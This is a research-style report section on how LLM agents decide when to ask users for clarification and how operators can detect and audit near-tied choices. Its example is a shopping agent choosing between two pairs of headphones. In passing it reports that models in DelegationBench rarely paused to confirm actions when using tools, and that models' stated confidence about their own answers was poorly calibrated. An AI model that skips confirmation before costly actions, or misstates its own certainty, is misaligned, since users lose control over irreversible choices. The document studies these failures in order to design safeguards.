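#### The cost of asking too often

Asking more questions does not always improve results. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised agents' success on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but asking too many was counterproductive. Agents also ask many questions about the wrong things. Of the 609 questions they asked in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test with simulated users, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

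Asking a person what to do is a greater burden when that person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separately models the interruption to the person, the time needed to answer and the delay while the agent waits. An agent in the model can search old records for the answer, continue with other work while its question is pending, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work may do better by asking early, since the person can reply while it works. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how the agents' questions delayed one another cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules.

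*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that it may be best to act before asking if the user can easily correct a mistake. For example, an agent could put one of two similar pairs of headphones in the basket and mention the other, but it should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket.

The model's own judgement about when to ask is a weak safeguard here. Pochampally found that all ten models in DelegationBench stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The surrounding program should therefore require confirmation before costly or irreversible actions.

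### Detecting close calls

A program has to recognise a near-tied choice before it can treat it differently. Reading the logit margin takes little compute where the provider makes it available, but a position bias or a long chain of reasoning can leave a wide margin on a near-tied choice.

An operator can instead ask the model how sure it is. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) give an example in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* where Claude Opus 4.7 put its chance of matching the answer key at 60%, then didn't match it in any of five runs. They also asked seven open models to estimate the difference in probability between their two most likely answers and to name the runner-up. The published averages imply that all seven scored worse than a constant guess would have. A stated probability therefore needs checking against actual choices before a program relies on it.

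#### Disagreement across runs

Repeated runs give more direct evidence. In *LLM Flip-Flops* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), Dianhuan Lin, an engineer at Datadog, proposes that operators use disagreement between runs to decide which cases people should review. Lin's examples come from cybersecurity, where a model may label the same activity malicious in one run and harmless in the next. A reviewer could then clarify the policy, correct a label or supply a missing fact.

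If a model's choices split 60/40 between two options, five runs will show a disagreement 91% of the time, but only 41% of the time if the split is 90/10. Repeated runs may also fail to reveal that a fact is missing if every run makes the same assumption about it. On 60 of Hosseini and colleagues' undecided bundle comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B never reported that information was missing, at either temperature 0 or 1.

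#### Predicting flips

If a model could predict when its answer would change, it would not need to be run repeatedly to find out. Zeng and colleagues test whether models can do this with a task called FLIP-DECISION. They run a model on an original prompt and an edited one and record whether its most common answer changes. Separately, they show the model both prompts and ask whether the edit would change its answer.

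In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so their combined weight is 623 pounds. The edited prompt adds that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, 1 pound less than the calculated weight. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, although both had predicted that the edit would make no difference.

Accuracy alone can mislead, because if only 5% of edits change a model's answer, always predicting "no flip" is right 95% of the time. The researchers therefore subtract the score of the best constant guess. Across nine tasks about a model's own behaviour, including FLIP-DECISION, the best of 18 models scored 0.147, where 0 is no better than that guess and 1 is the maximum.

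Training on such tasks raised the average score of three open models, but the models weren't consistently better than other models at predicting their own flips. A Qwen model trained on the task predicted Llama's flips better than Llama did, so an operator might do as well using a separate model to predict flips. Many of the edits were hints or instructions, which can change an answer even when the original preference was clear. The test is therefore weak evidence about flips caused by a different product order or a rounding error.

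### A worked audit of one decision

An operator can measure how close a decision is to a tie by changing its inputs and recording what the agent chooses. For example, if a shopping agent has to choose between headphones A and B, and B costs $130, the operator can run a copy of the agent that cannot place real orders and vary only the price of A. Chawla and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders, under several wordings and with random labels, and the same precautions work here.

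Six prices, two orders, two wordings and 50 runs of each combination make 1,200 runs. The operator then calculates three flip rates at each price by comparing pairs of runs:

- repeat: the same order and wording;
- reorder: the same wording but opposite orders;
- reword: the same order but different wordings.

The table shows the expected results for an invented agent that values A at $6 more than B. Its noise scale is $1, and it adds $3 to the value of whichever product comes first. One wording adds $1 to the value of A, and the other subtracts $1 from it.

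| Price of A | Value gap in favour of A | A chosen | Repeat flips | Reorder flips | Reword flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $126 | $10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $130 | $6 | 97% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| $132 | $4 | 84% | 18% | 31% | 25% |
| $134 | $2 | 65% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| $136 | $0 | 50% | 12% | 87% | 13% |
| $138 | −$2 | 35% | 19% | 68% | 26% |

The agent chooses each product half the time when A costs $136, so the indifference point is a premium of $6. The operator would not know the gaps in advance, but can now calculate each one by subtracting its premium from $6. With 50 runs per combination, the $136 row alone is enough to estimate the indifference point to within about 60 cents.

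Repeated runs disagree less often at the indifference point than at a gap of $2 or $4, because position bias determines most choices there. Reordering the options reveals the tie, since 87% of choices then flip. A's share also rises steadily as its price falls, so position bias alone does not explain the even split at $136. An agent that barely responds to price may have no indifference point within a realistic price range, and the operator would have to vary another attribute, such as the rating.

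If the agent takes several steps before it buys, the operator should start each run from the same saved state and compare the final purchases.

Suppose the shop charges $134 for A. The agent favours A by $2, but swapping the order of the products changes its choice 68% of the time. Averaging the log-odds over both orders and wordings removes the known biases and gives A an 88% chance. The operator could then have the program buy A, since more runs would save the agent very little by its own valuation. But the audit measured only what the agent values. If A is more comfortable and B has a longer battery life, that difference may be worth far more than $2 to the buyer, and asking the buyer one question would be worth the interruption.
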